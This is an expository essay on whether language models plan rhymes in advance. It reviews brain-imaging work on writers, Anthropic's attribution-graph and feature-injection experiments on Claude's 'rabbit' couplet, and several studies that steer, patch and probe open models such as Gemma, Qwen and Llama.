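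Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex fell while people composed, as it had in the rappers, but returned when they revised. The medial prefrontal cortex was active in both stages. Experts and novices showed similar patterns, but dorsolateral activity fell more in experts during composition. Liu and colleagues concluded that writers relax control while they produce material and restore it to judge the result, and that experts may be better at relaxing it.

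Mayakovsky's habits fit this division. He locked finished poems in his desk for several days because he could not see their faults while he was still excited about them. For urgent work, he advised making the fair copy in the evening rather than the morning, since the poet could glance at it the next day and find much that was easy to improve.

Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is as uncertain here as it was for the rappers. Revising also requires reading an existing text and comparing it with alternatives, which could raise dorsolateral activity even if the writer were no more critical than before. The fall in activity also doesn't appear in all forms of writing. *Mapping the artistic brain*, a meta-analysis of studies of artistic creativity, cites an experiment by Howard-Jones and colleagues in which making up a story raised activity in several frontal regions.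 The experimenters took this as a sign that people were monitoring their ideas and keeping more possibilities in mind.

Restrictions on the writer may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Statistical Properties of Musical Creativity*, a review of research on musical improvisation, the dorsolateral region becomes more active when musicians must improvise with a fixed set of notes, because they have to remember which notes they may use. It becomes less active when they can play anything. A poet who must rhyme is like the musicians with a fixed set of notes, especially if someone else has chosen the rhymes.

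*Bouts-rimés* would be a simple way to test this. Poets in the scanner could write some stanzas freely and others to a list of rhyme words. Half of the lists would stay on the screen, and the poets would have to remember the rest. If the dorsolateral region were more active than during free writing only with the remembered lists, the extra activity would come from holding the words in mind. If it were also more active with the lists on the screen, writing each line toward a fixed ending would itself seem to require more control.

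## The rhyme word Claude 3.5 Haiku selects before the line

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published their experiment with the carrot couplet. They traced the parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation that led to the word "rabbit", then changed those parts and had the model write the line again.

### A readable substitute for the model

Claude computes mainly with attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position. The neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues suspect this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

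The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that uses features in place of neurons. It has 30 million features across all its layers, and only a small share of them are active at any moment.

The replacement model only approximates Claude. For each prompt, the researchers copy Claude's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the earlier ones. They also add error terms to make up the remaining difference between the two models. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they roughly indicate how much the features leave unexplained.

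The researchers then choose a word the model produced and work backwards from it. They calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered that word's probability, which earlier features activated those features, and so on back to the prompt. The result is an attribution graph, a network of features linked by their effects on one another. A full graph is too large to read, so they remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.

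In a simple example from the same paper, Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote the name of a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, Claude answered "Sacramento".

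Lindsey and colleagues needed that last experiment because an attribution graph describes the replacement model and can only suggest what happens in Claude. They chose the feature groups before measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results. But their procedure holds the changed features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects inside the model agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the text Claude writes.

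### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt for the poem was the heading "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line about the carrot. The researchers took the most probable token at each step, which produced the line about the starving rabbit, and then traced the graph back from "rabbit".

Features active at "it", the last token of "grab it", activate a group of features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". This group activates features for two words that could end the next line, "rabbit" and "habit". Both sets of features are active at the line-break token, before Claude has written any of the second line. At the end of that line, the "rabbit" features activate other features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

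The label "eet/it/et" is loose, because "eet" and "it" have different vowels. A full rhyme with "grab it" also has to match the "ab". Lindsey and colleagues found other groups of features that promote the earlier sounds of a possible ending, including one for words that contain the "ab" in "grab". Together, the two kinds of sound feature would favour "rabbit" and "habit" over a word such as "meet".

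It is less clear how Claude represents these sounds, since it was trained on text rather than speech. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), a study of a Llama model from Meta, argues that such models store phonetic information about each token and have circuits to retrieve it. It criticises the Claude study for not rigorously examining the phonetic representations that Claude's rhyme circuits depend on. The criticism is fair, but it concerns how the model finds words that rhyme, which doesn't affect the evidence that Claude has an ending before it starts the line.

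The first three words, "His hunger was", could lead to either of the two active endings. The next word, "like", suits "rabbit" much better than "habit". Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph tracing back from "like", and it contains the same "rabbit" features at the line break. These features activate a group of comparison features, which are usually active just before phrases such as "like a" and which promote "like". So the planned last word of the line helped to produce a word that comes three words before it.

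The evidence for backward planning is that the "rabbit" features influence words earlier in the line. If they had only promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line, Claude would have been planning forward but not backward.

Models often keep information at tokens that have little meaning of their own, which may explain why the planned word appears at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues saw features for a harmful request become active at the line breaks after the request. They also cite earlier work in which models stored the sentiment of a passage at its commas.

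### Changing the ending

The researchers tested the graph by changing Claude's features at the line break. They suppressed the features for the planned words and rhyme sounds by setting each to a negative multiple of its usual value, and injected features for other words and sounds that the poem had not activated. They then measured the probability of each possible last word. Changing the planned-word and rhyme features strongly affected these probabilities, which is evidence of forward planning.

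They then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at a different token each time. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it had played the role that "rabbit" plays here. It responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, not just poetry, even when the word is misspelled. The change affected the last word only when the researchers made it at the line break.

If Claude looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, a change just before the last word should matter at least as much as one made six tokens earlier. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features does little to test this, because they are active only at the line break, and suppressing an inactive feature should have little effect. Injecting "green" is more informative. It could in principle have worked at any position, but it worked only at the line break, so the later computation seems to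 take the ending from there.

Finally, the researchers changed the features at the line break and had Claude rewrite the whole second line. They drew 500 samples for each experiment to estimate how often each ending came up. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit", and the earlier words changed to suit the new ending. With "green" injected, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed, but that Anthropic calls sensible.

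The loss of the rhyme helps distinguish rhyme-first from sound-first composition. A writer who had chosen only the sound *-abbit* would resist "green", but Claude ended the line with the injected word even though it broke the rhyme. The graph does begin with sound, since the rhyme features activate the words, but the model has moved from the sound to particular words by the time it finishes processing the line break.

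Lindsey and colleagues argue that this is more than the model predicting its own output. Claude had more than one ending available, and steering it from one to the other changed what it wrote. A probe that detected "rabbit" at the line break would not have shown either.

### Twenty-five poems

A couplet about a carrot easily suggests "rabbit", so the result could be a special case. To test this, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

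If both words went into every poem, 35 of 50 lines were successes. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 81%, assuming the lines are independent. Lindsey and colleagues print some of the successes.

| Subject of the first line | Second line without steering | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight (ends in "light") | Illuminating the peaceful night | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
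| Clouds and rain (ends in "fall") | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books (ends in "delight") | Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| A bot (ends in "Claude") | Whose responses were never flawed | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

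A line counted as a success if it ended with the injected word. It didn't have to rhyme, and none of these eight lines does. It didn't have to make much sense either, as the line about the green and helpful bot shows. One of the listed successes ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", which the researchers don't explain. They may have accepted near-synonyms, in which case Claude produced the exact word less than 70% of the time, or they may have included the line by mistake.

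Counting the last words of lines tests forward planning. A model that planned only forward could have kept the old line and changed only its last word, writing "Illuminating the peaceful rabbit". Claude instead wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit, and it mentioned a verdant meadow before "green". These lines are evidence that the planned word affects the wording before it, although one printed example doesn't show how much the second line would have varied without steering.

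Three of the four "rabbit" lines contain "like a", as does the carrot couplet, but none of the "green" lines do. This would be expected if "rabbit" features activate comparison features in other poems too, but it may also be because a comparison is the easiest way to get a rabbit into a poem about rain or books. Four lines that the researchers picked from their successes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

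The examples in the table suggest that injecting "rabbit" gives Claude a word to end the line with, and doesn't only make it write about rabbits. The pages that "hop and bounce" do fit a simple change of subject. But a change of subject alone would let the word appear anywhere in the line, and in the printed examples it comes at the end. The position test on the carrot poem also suggests a plan for the end of the line, because "green" had no effect when the researchers injected it in the middle.

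The 70% figure also doesn't measure how often Claude plans its own rhymes, because the researchers supplied the ending, as the challenger does in a *pie forzado*.

### Where the evidence is weaker

When Lindsey and colleagues looked for planned words in Claude's poems without adding any, they found features for such words in about half of the poems. They offer two explanations for the rest. The replacement model may lack a feature for the word that Claude had planned, or Claude may not always plan. The first would allow Claude to plan nearly every rhyme, while the second would mean that it often chooses late. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

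Activation patching could help show, without a full set of features, whether the model also plans the rhyme word in the half of the poems where the researchers found no features for it. They could replace the model's state at the line break with its state from another poem. If the second line's ending then followed the other poem, the line break would hold information about the ending that the features had missed. If it didn't, it would be more likely that the model chooses the rhyme word late in those poems.

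The researchers also chose the carrot couplet from among their successes. They report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that each shows that a mechanism operates in a particular context, but not how common it is. The quarter covers every kind of prompt in the study, including arithmetic and medical questions, so it is weak evidence about poems in particular.

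Even when the method works on a short, simple prompt, it captures only part of what the model does, according to Anthropic, and a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude almost always uses several routes to an answer at once. In the Dallas example, some features lead from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. Claude may also reach "rabbit" by several routes, because once it has written "like a starving", the meaning of the line already calls for an animal. The experiments show that the plan at the line break has a large effect on the ending, but other routes could still contribute.

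At the end of the line, the graph contains a late feature that becomes active just before "rabbit". It lowers that word's probability while raising the probability of fragments such as "ra" and "bit". Similar features appear before other words that Claude is about to write. The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence but aren't sure of their role.

The graph also leaves out part of how information gets from the line break to the last word. Attention carries information between those positions, and the replacement model copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers can therefore show that the "rabbit" features at the line break affect the end of the line, but not why the model attends to the line break when it reaches the end.

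The strength of the intervention also matters, because a strong enough one can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and what it writes then may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. The paper's text doesn't give the strength used for the poems. In another of its experiments, in which Claude had to give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers applied six times the natural level of activity and called this unnatural. The change began to work at about four times the natural level. If the poems needed similar strength, the 70% would be better evidence of what the planning position can do than of what ordinarily happens there. The tracing of "rabbit" and "like" doesn't have this problem, because it describes Claude's activity while it wrote the original line.

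Anthropic has not released Claude's parameters, so outside researchers can't check the strength by changing Claude 3.5 Haiku's features and repeating the experiment. They have turned to open models instead. Maar and colleagues report planning even in small ones, while Ma and Rui find that a model does not always use a rhyme that researchers can read from it.

### Rhymes in newer Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have since studied rhyming in two newer models with different tools. In 2026 they introduced a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the method indicated Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit". According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, the researchers applied the method at the couplet's line break.

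The method uses two copies of the model. One receives the activity at a given token and writes a paragraph about it, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that paragraph alone. The two copies are trained together, so the first learns to write descriptions that let the second rebuild the activity. Unlike an attribution graph, these descriptions don't require anyone to label features by hand.

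A description that mentions "rabbit" is weaker evidence than the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The copy that writes the description is itself a language model, so if the activity at the line break contains information about a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the copy could infer "rabbit" even if Opus 4.6 had not yet done so. The description also doesn't show that Opus 4.6 uses the word to write the line.

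Opus 4.6 may also have seen the carrot couplet in training. The couplet had been public since March 2025, with many articles about its last word, and the model came out in February 2026. If its training text included the couplet, "rabbit" at the line break might be a memory of the published second line. The model would still be representing a later word in advance, but that would tell us little about how it composes a new rhyme.

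*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper, published in July 2026, also describes changing the planned word, but in a different couplet. The paper is mainly about whether models have a small set of internal representations that they can report on and reason with, somewhat as people can with conscious thoughts. In its rhyme example, the opening line was "The soldier marched into the night," and the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, by the paper's default) answered with "Prepared to face the coming fight."

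To find the planned word, the researchers used a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they worked out which direction of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts so that it wouldn't depend on one passage. The lens turns the activity at a single position into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce. The list at the start of the soldier poem's second line included "fight".

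The researchers then swapped the strengths of "fight" and "light" in the model's activity. To use invented numbers, if the activity at some position had a strength of 6 in the direction for "fight" and 1 in the direction for "light", the swap would make them 1 and 6 and leave everything unrelated to the two words unchanged. After the swap, the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

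The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence of backward planning, since the model wrote a different word to lead up to the new rhyme. Both endings rhyme with "night", so only the model's choice within the rhyme family changed. The exchange is cleaner than injecting "green", which made Claude 3.5 Haiku drop the rhyme. It also pushes the model less far from its normal state, because it uses the existing strengths.

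The soldier couplet is less informative about when Sonnet 4.5 chose the word. The researchers made the swap at every token position, and "morning" comes directly before "light". The result would look the same whether the model chose its ending at the start of the line or only one word before the end. The lens reading at the start of the line supports an early choice, but the paper reports no rhyme test like that of Lindsey's team, who moved the change from token to token. The paper's systematic test of such swaps used 50 factual questions, not poems, and the swaps succeeded on 70% of them in Sonnet 4.5.

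The same paper also tests longer poems. At each position, the researchers removed the lens's ten strongest word directions across a band of layers, sparing any word the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a passage was positive or negative about as well as before, but its sonnets scored well below those of an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A sonnet needs many planned rhymes, so this drop would be expected if the removed words included future line endings. However, translation and summarising, which don't require rhyme, also suffered. To isolate the effect of rhyme, the researchers could remove only the words that rhyme with an earlier line and compare the result with removing the same number of unrelated words.

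## Attempts to find the same thing in other models

Researchers in four 2026 studies looked for planned rhymes in open models and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a "universal mechanism" present even in models with a billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the larger models they traced seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one in which changing the state at the line break changes the rhyme. Jacopin found no such effect in four small models.

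| Study | Models | Parameters | Poems | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families | 1 to 32 billion | 1,050 opening lines in ten rhyme families | The state at the end of the opening line, by steering |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5, all Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 985 opening lines on 43 topics | Features for rhyme sounds and line endings |
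| Ma and Rui | 14, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families | 0.6 to 70 billion | 1,200 couplets for probes, 5 pairs of prompts for patching | The state at the end of the opening line, by patching |
| Jacopin | 4, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families | 0.6 to 2.6 billion | A few four-line poems | Features for single words, and the state at the line break |

### Steering a model into another rhyme family

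Maar's group wanted a test cheap enough to run on many models. Training a readable substitute like the one Anthropic built for Claude takes days on an expensive processor, even for a modest-sized model. The group instead had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each rhyme family. From 85 of the lines in each family they computed steering vectors, which are lists of numbers to add to a model's internal state. The vector that pushes a model from *-ing* towards *-air* is

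1.5 × (average state for *-air* lines − average state for *-ing* lines).

Averaging removes much of what is specific to one line, such as its subject, and keeps what the lines of a family share, especially the sound. The researchers added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the opening line or the line-break token after it, then had the model write the second line. For each family, they sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 unused opening lines, so every success rate is based on 1,000 couplets.

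Nearly all the models came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests. Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more consistently than base models. Steering at the last word of the opening line worked in all 23 models. Most then used the new rhyme family about as often as they had rhymed without steering. The rate was much lower only in the models that rhymed least consistently, such as the one-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3.

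The change to Claude 3.5 Haiku took effect at the line break. Among the other models, steering at that token had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (9B means 9 billion parameters). Consistent with this, a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" also tends to be active at the line break after the first line of such a couplet, but not after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break, and steering at the line break doesn't work in that model.

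### What steering the last word proves

Maar and colleagues reason that if an early position held no plan for a later word, changing that position would not change the later word in a predictable way. This inference fails for the last word of the opening line, because in any model that rhymes, the first line's ending must influence the second's, no matter when the model chooses the second rhyme word.

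Steering can succeed completely even if the model never chooses an ending in advance. One of their opening lines is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". A model that always chooses late would write the second line for its sense and use its record of "brick" to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. If a researcher changed that record to carry the sound of *-ain*, the model would write the same words up to that point, then use the altered record and end on "rain". Similarly, if someone replaced the first line on a poet's page while the poet was busy with the second, even a poet who never thinks about rhyme until the last word would rhyme with the replacement.

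Changing the rhyme by intervening at the line break is somewhat stronger evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound of its own. The model must have moved the rhyme there from the last word. But a model that chooses its rhyming word only at the end of the second line could retrieve the sound from the line break as easily as from "brick". To show an early choice, an intervention has to change the words the model writes in the middle of the second line, because a model that chooses late writes those without regard to the rhyme.

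Some of the lines that Maar and colleagues print show that steering a model towards a new rhyme may barely change the middle of a line. Gemma 2 9B followed the brick line with "And stood for years, a testament to stick". When the researchers steered it at the line break towards *-ore*, using a vector taken from a probe, one of its answers was "And stood for years, a testament to yore". Only the last word differs, and choosing a rhyme late tends to produce forced endings like "a testament to stick". Other steered lines did change earlier, such as "And stood steadfast, defying winter's core". The model samples its words at random, so single lines can't show how often each happens.

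### Looking back for the rhyme sound

Hanna and Ameisen found something close to this late lookup in Qwen-3. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, which used similar methods. For each Qwen-3 model, they took up to 100 couplets that the model had completed with a rhyme and traced the computation back from the rhyme word.

In the larger models the same sequence appeared repeatedly:

1. The model writes the opening of the second line with little sign of a planned ending.
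2. As the end of the line approaches, features become active that normally respond a few tokens before a line break.
3. These features direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line of verse.
4. Attention copies the rhyme sound from there into the second line. Qwen-3 usually represents the sound in parts, so that *-ayed* consists of one feature for the vowel and another for the final *d*.
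5. The sound features stay active until the model writes a word that fits them, and the end-of-line features then close the line.

The researchers tested the steps by changing the features. When they strengthened the features for an approaching line end fivefold, starting early in the second line, all models but the smallest rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the same features, fewer than 20% of couplets rhymed in the models above 0.6 billion parameters, although all of them had rhymed before. Reversing the end-of-line features after the first line had a similar effect, because the model could no longer locate the rhyme. The lines remained fluent in both cases, so the changes hadn't simply broken the model.

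Suppressing the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthening those from a couplet with a different rhyme led the 14-billion-parameter model to produce the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. Without any interference, about 60% of its couplets rhymed correctly.

Gemma seems to use a related mechanism. Maar and colleagues traced the effect of steering in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. In four couplets, the researchers gave the unsteered model only the output that these two heads produce under steering, and this recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect. In one couplet, the first line ends in "a striking pain" and the model continues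 "Now he's laid upon the floor, in vain". Steering towards the rhymes of "brick" made "quite sick" more likely than "in vain", so the choice at this late point affected two words.

### Whether the line prepares for its ending

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it plans both forward, for a word at least two tokens away, and backward, so that the planned word influences the words before it. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas". This would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

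To test couplets for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared two versions of the second line, one that the model wrote normally and one that it wrote while they steered it towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each and had the model supply it, with the steering still on. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the normal one. It did about equally well after both. The results for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters leaned slightly towards preparation, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning was absent. In his introduction, Jacopin credits them with reproducing rhyme planning on Qwen-3, but they reproduced only forward planning, and only for a rhyme sound.

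Steering changed the middle words in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, where a steered line diverged from the original earlier than random variation would explain. In the two smallest models, steering had no more effect than chance. So in the larger models the rhyme sound influences words before the end of the line, but those words don't make the rhyme easier to reach.

Maar and colleagues got a more positive result from their regeneration test, in which the model supplies the missing last word of the second line without seeing the first. If a model had prepared for "trick" when it wrote "And stood for years, enduring every", it should supply an *-ick* word more often than chance. All 23 models beat chance, defined as the average rate at which they produced words from the other rhyme families. After lines written under steering, the models supplied words from the new family about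 as often as they supplied words from the original family after normal lines, so steering had changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

The researchers also measured how early steering can begin to change a model's predictions. They took second lines that the model had already written and compared its predictions for every next token with and without steering. In one example, steering Gemma 3 27B from *-ee* to *-ight* changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". Among models that rhyme reliably, however, an earlier effect didn't mean better rhymes, and the rhyme word sometimes came before the line's natural end.

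The regeneration test doesn't rule out an effect of theme, because words that rhyme can also share a subject. Lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright", for example, will often be about the evening. A vector averaged over such lines may make a model write about lamps and stars as well as favour *-ight* rhymes. If the model then wrote a line about lamps, it would often end it with "light" when asked to finish that line with the first line removed, even if it had planned nothing. For some rhyme families, the researchers reduced this risk by using five lines for each of 17 rhyme words, though 17 words can still mostly suit one subject. Steering with lines about the evening that end in words such as "dusk" and "star" would show how much of the effect comes from the theme.

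The theme may also explain why the two tests disagree. Hanna and Ameisen steered with features that respond to short fragments of sound, which carry less meaning than an average over whole lines. But their test could have missed some preparation. With the first line still present and the steering still on, a model can produce the new rhyme whatever words come before it, which would hide any help those words give. Running both tests on the same lines would distinguish between these explanations.

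### Choosing a word a little early

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of backward planning in short phrases. They had the models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the noun that requires it. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped produce "an". Strengthening such features made "an" more likely in the cases where a model had failed to write it.

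This is planning one word ahead. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model also planned a rhyme ahead. Features for "night" became active before it wrote "in the night", so it had apparently chosen the rhyme word before writing "in the". When the researchers strengthened features of this kind while models continued children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word the feature represented, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense and showed a change in the words before it.

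Hanna and Ameisen suggest why such planning may come late in a model's development. During its main training, a model predicts the next word of text that others wrote. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway and the model can then easily predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Later training, which rewards a model for text it wrote itself, would put more pressure on it to plan. This fits the higher planning scores that Maar and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models, though tuning also made those models better at rhyming in general, which raises the scores by itself.

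### The line break in fourteen models

Ma and Rui distinguish between information that is present at a position and information that the model uses. To check whether information about the rhyme was present, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the endings, and let each model complete the second lines. They then trained probes to predict the model's rhyme word from its state at the line break and, for comparison, at the tokens that followed.

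In the larger models, the probes at the line break were much more accurate than those at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the difference in accuracy at the best layer rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest model of each family. At eight tokens ahead, about the usual distance to the rhyme, similar probes trained on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models therefore keep unusually clear information about a coming rhyme at the line break.

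To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched between prompts that differ only in the first rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched at either the rhyme word or the line break, and counted how often the second line then followed the other prompt's rhyme. Each result in the table comes from patching all layers at once, using five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

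| Model family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | New rhyme after patching the first rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1%, 15%, 42%, 53%, 63%, 76% | 7%, 2%, 7%, 2%, 7%, 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37%, 78%, 90%, 85% | 1%, 0%, 0%, 67% |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59%, 87%, 79%, 75% | 2%, 0%, 0%, 2% |

The state at the line break controlled the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 70B has far more parameters, and a probe can read the rhyme from its state at the line break, but replacing that state didn't change the rhyme. This is the clearest evidence in the four studies that a successful probe doesn't show that the model is planning.

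Patching one layer at a time showed how the 27-billion-parameter model differs. In its early layers, changing the state at the first rhyme word redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this stopped working, and changing the state at the line break began to work instead, redirecting 63% of the rhymes at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. They traced most of it to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Passing only the changed rhyme word through these heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the entire state at the best single layer.

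The 63% is imprecise because there were so few prompts (95% interval 48% to 78%). But Ma and Rui also repeated the comparison with steering vectors and many more lines in the largest model of each family. Steering at the line break in the middle layers of Gemma 3 27B redirected 85% to 95% of the rhymes, while steering had no effect in the other two models. Maar's group had independently found that Gemma 3 27B was an exception.

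The handoff is evidence of where Gemma 3 27B keeps a rhyme, but not that the model has chosen a word. The five heads copy information from the last word of the first line, and that information could be only the word's sound. Ma and Rui count only whether the second line ends in the new rhyme, and the prompts they print already include three words of that line, so the experiment can't show whether patching would have changed the line's opening. One of their patched couplets, which used a state copied from a line ending in "joy", is about children who laughed in bliss "until they all became a toy". The ending rhymes with "joy", but nothing earlier in the sentence leads up to a toy.

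### Injecting a word into small models

Jacopin tried to repeat the Claude experiment, in which researchers injected "green" at one position after another. He used four small models with six public sets of features, all on a single consumer graphics card. Anthropic's researchers had found their features by tracing back from a finished rhyme. No suitable tool exists for doing this with the public feature sets on that kind of hardware, so he searched for features that directly promote particular rhyming words.

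At first he used poems that stopped just before the last word of the fourth line. Injecting a feature for a different word had a clear effect at only one position in each of his seven combinations of model and feature set. In six of them it was the final token before the missing rhyme, and in the seventh it was the token before that. In two combinations the injected word became likely enough to appear in the text, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Injecting the feature at the line breaks had no effect. Randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the final token, though a much weaker one. We can therefore learn little from the position, because a change made next to the output affects the output directly.

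Jacopin cut the poems off after the third line, so that the model had a whole line to plan, and injected the feature for a word at the line break. With Gemma 2 2B, he injected "around" into a poem whose third line ends in "about". The injected words opened the fourth line in 703 of 720 samples from this model, and in none without the injection. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out". The feature strongly affected the next word, but by the end of the line the model had returned to the rhyme the poem required.

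Lines ending in the injected word's rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these repeated "around" at the end. Without them the rise is from 17 to 23, which chance could easily produce. Jacopin also counted only lines in which the injected word doesn't appear before the last word, and the number then fell from 20 to 4. He takes this as a sign that injection removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. But the injected word opened 703 of the 720 lines, so this rule excludes almost all of them and a fall was nearly inevitable. The safer conclusion is that injection at the line break changed few rhymes or none, compared with 70% of lines in Claude.

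A plan might exist in a form that Jacopin's features don't represent, so he also ran a test without features. He paired poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the model's entire state at the line break from one to the other, in every layer. The rhyme switched to the source poem's rhyme family in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Gemma 2 2B rhymed correctly in 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines (28%), so if the line break had carried the whole rhyme, about 350 lines should have switched. Such small models can probably be redirected, since in Ma and Rui's patching experiments, replacing the first rhyme word switched 37% of rhymes in Gemma 3 1B and 78% in Gemma 3 4B.

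Jacopin describes his findings as a boundary condition rather than a refutation. He estimates that his largest model is two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and his experiments provide no evidence about Claude. He ran the patching test only on Gemma 2 2B because Llama 3.2 1B hardly rhymes on the kind of poem the test requires. For the injection test, he had at most four suitable poems per model, since these base models rhyme only when the prompt leads them to. His search also favours features that make a model output a word immediately, which are poorly suited to detecting a plan to output it later.

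He suggests that small models may not plan, that the plan may take a form his features miss, or that the models may choose the rhyme at the last moment. An earlier version of his paper presented late choice as a finding, but he withdrew that claim after reviewers objected and now says only that he did not recover a plan. The patching result counts against a plan hidden at the line break of Gemma 2 2B, but the rhyme sound could still reach the second line directly from the rhyme word, as it does in Qwen-3.

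### Why the studies disagree

The Claude researchers changed a word, whereas Maar, Hanna and their co-authors mostly changed a rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues also tried to choose between two words in the same rhyme family. They gave Gemma an opening line about a forest path that ended in "tight" and steered it at the line break towards either "light" or "night". Steering changed the target word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between families did. They tested only one opening line, but the result suggests that these models settle the sound by the line break and the word less firmly or later. That would make them closer to sound-first than to rhyme-first writers. Maar and colleagues suspect that planning for specific words emerges with size and would work better in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

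The choice of features can change a result just as much. In one of Jacopin's combinations, replacing a feature for a rhyme family with one close to the target word increased the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. Even then the probability was only 0.009, too low to change much of the text, so the ratio is large mostly because the baseline was tiny. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also misses a fair number of them. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the researchers changed the wrong features or too few, which is one reason to give a null result more weight when it comes from patching the whole state.

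Steering vectors have a similar problem. Jacopin repeated Maar's method on three models, but at a fixed depth, whereas Maar's group searched for the best layer. The vectors varied tenfold in size between models, so the same multiplier steered some models much more strongly than others. It cut the rhyme rate in Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30%, while a smaller multiplier raised the rate in Gemma 2 2B by 20 points. Tuning the intervention for each model, as Maar's group did, makes comparisons safer, but choosing the best of many layers and positions also biases the results towards success.

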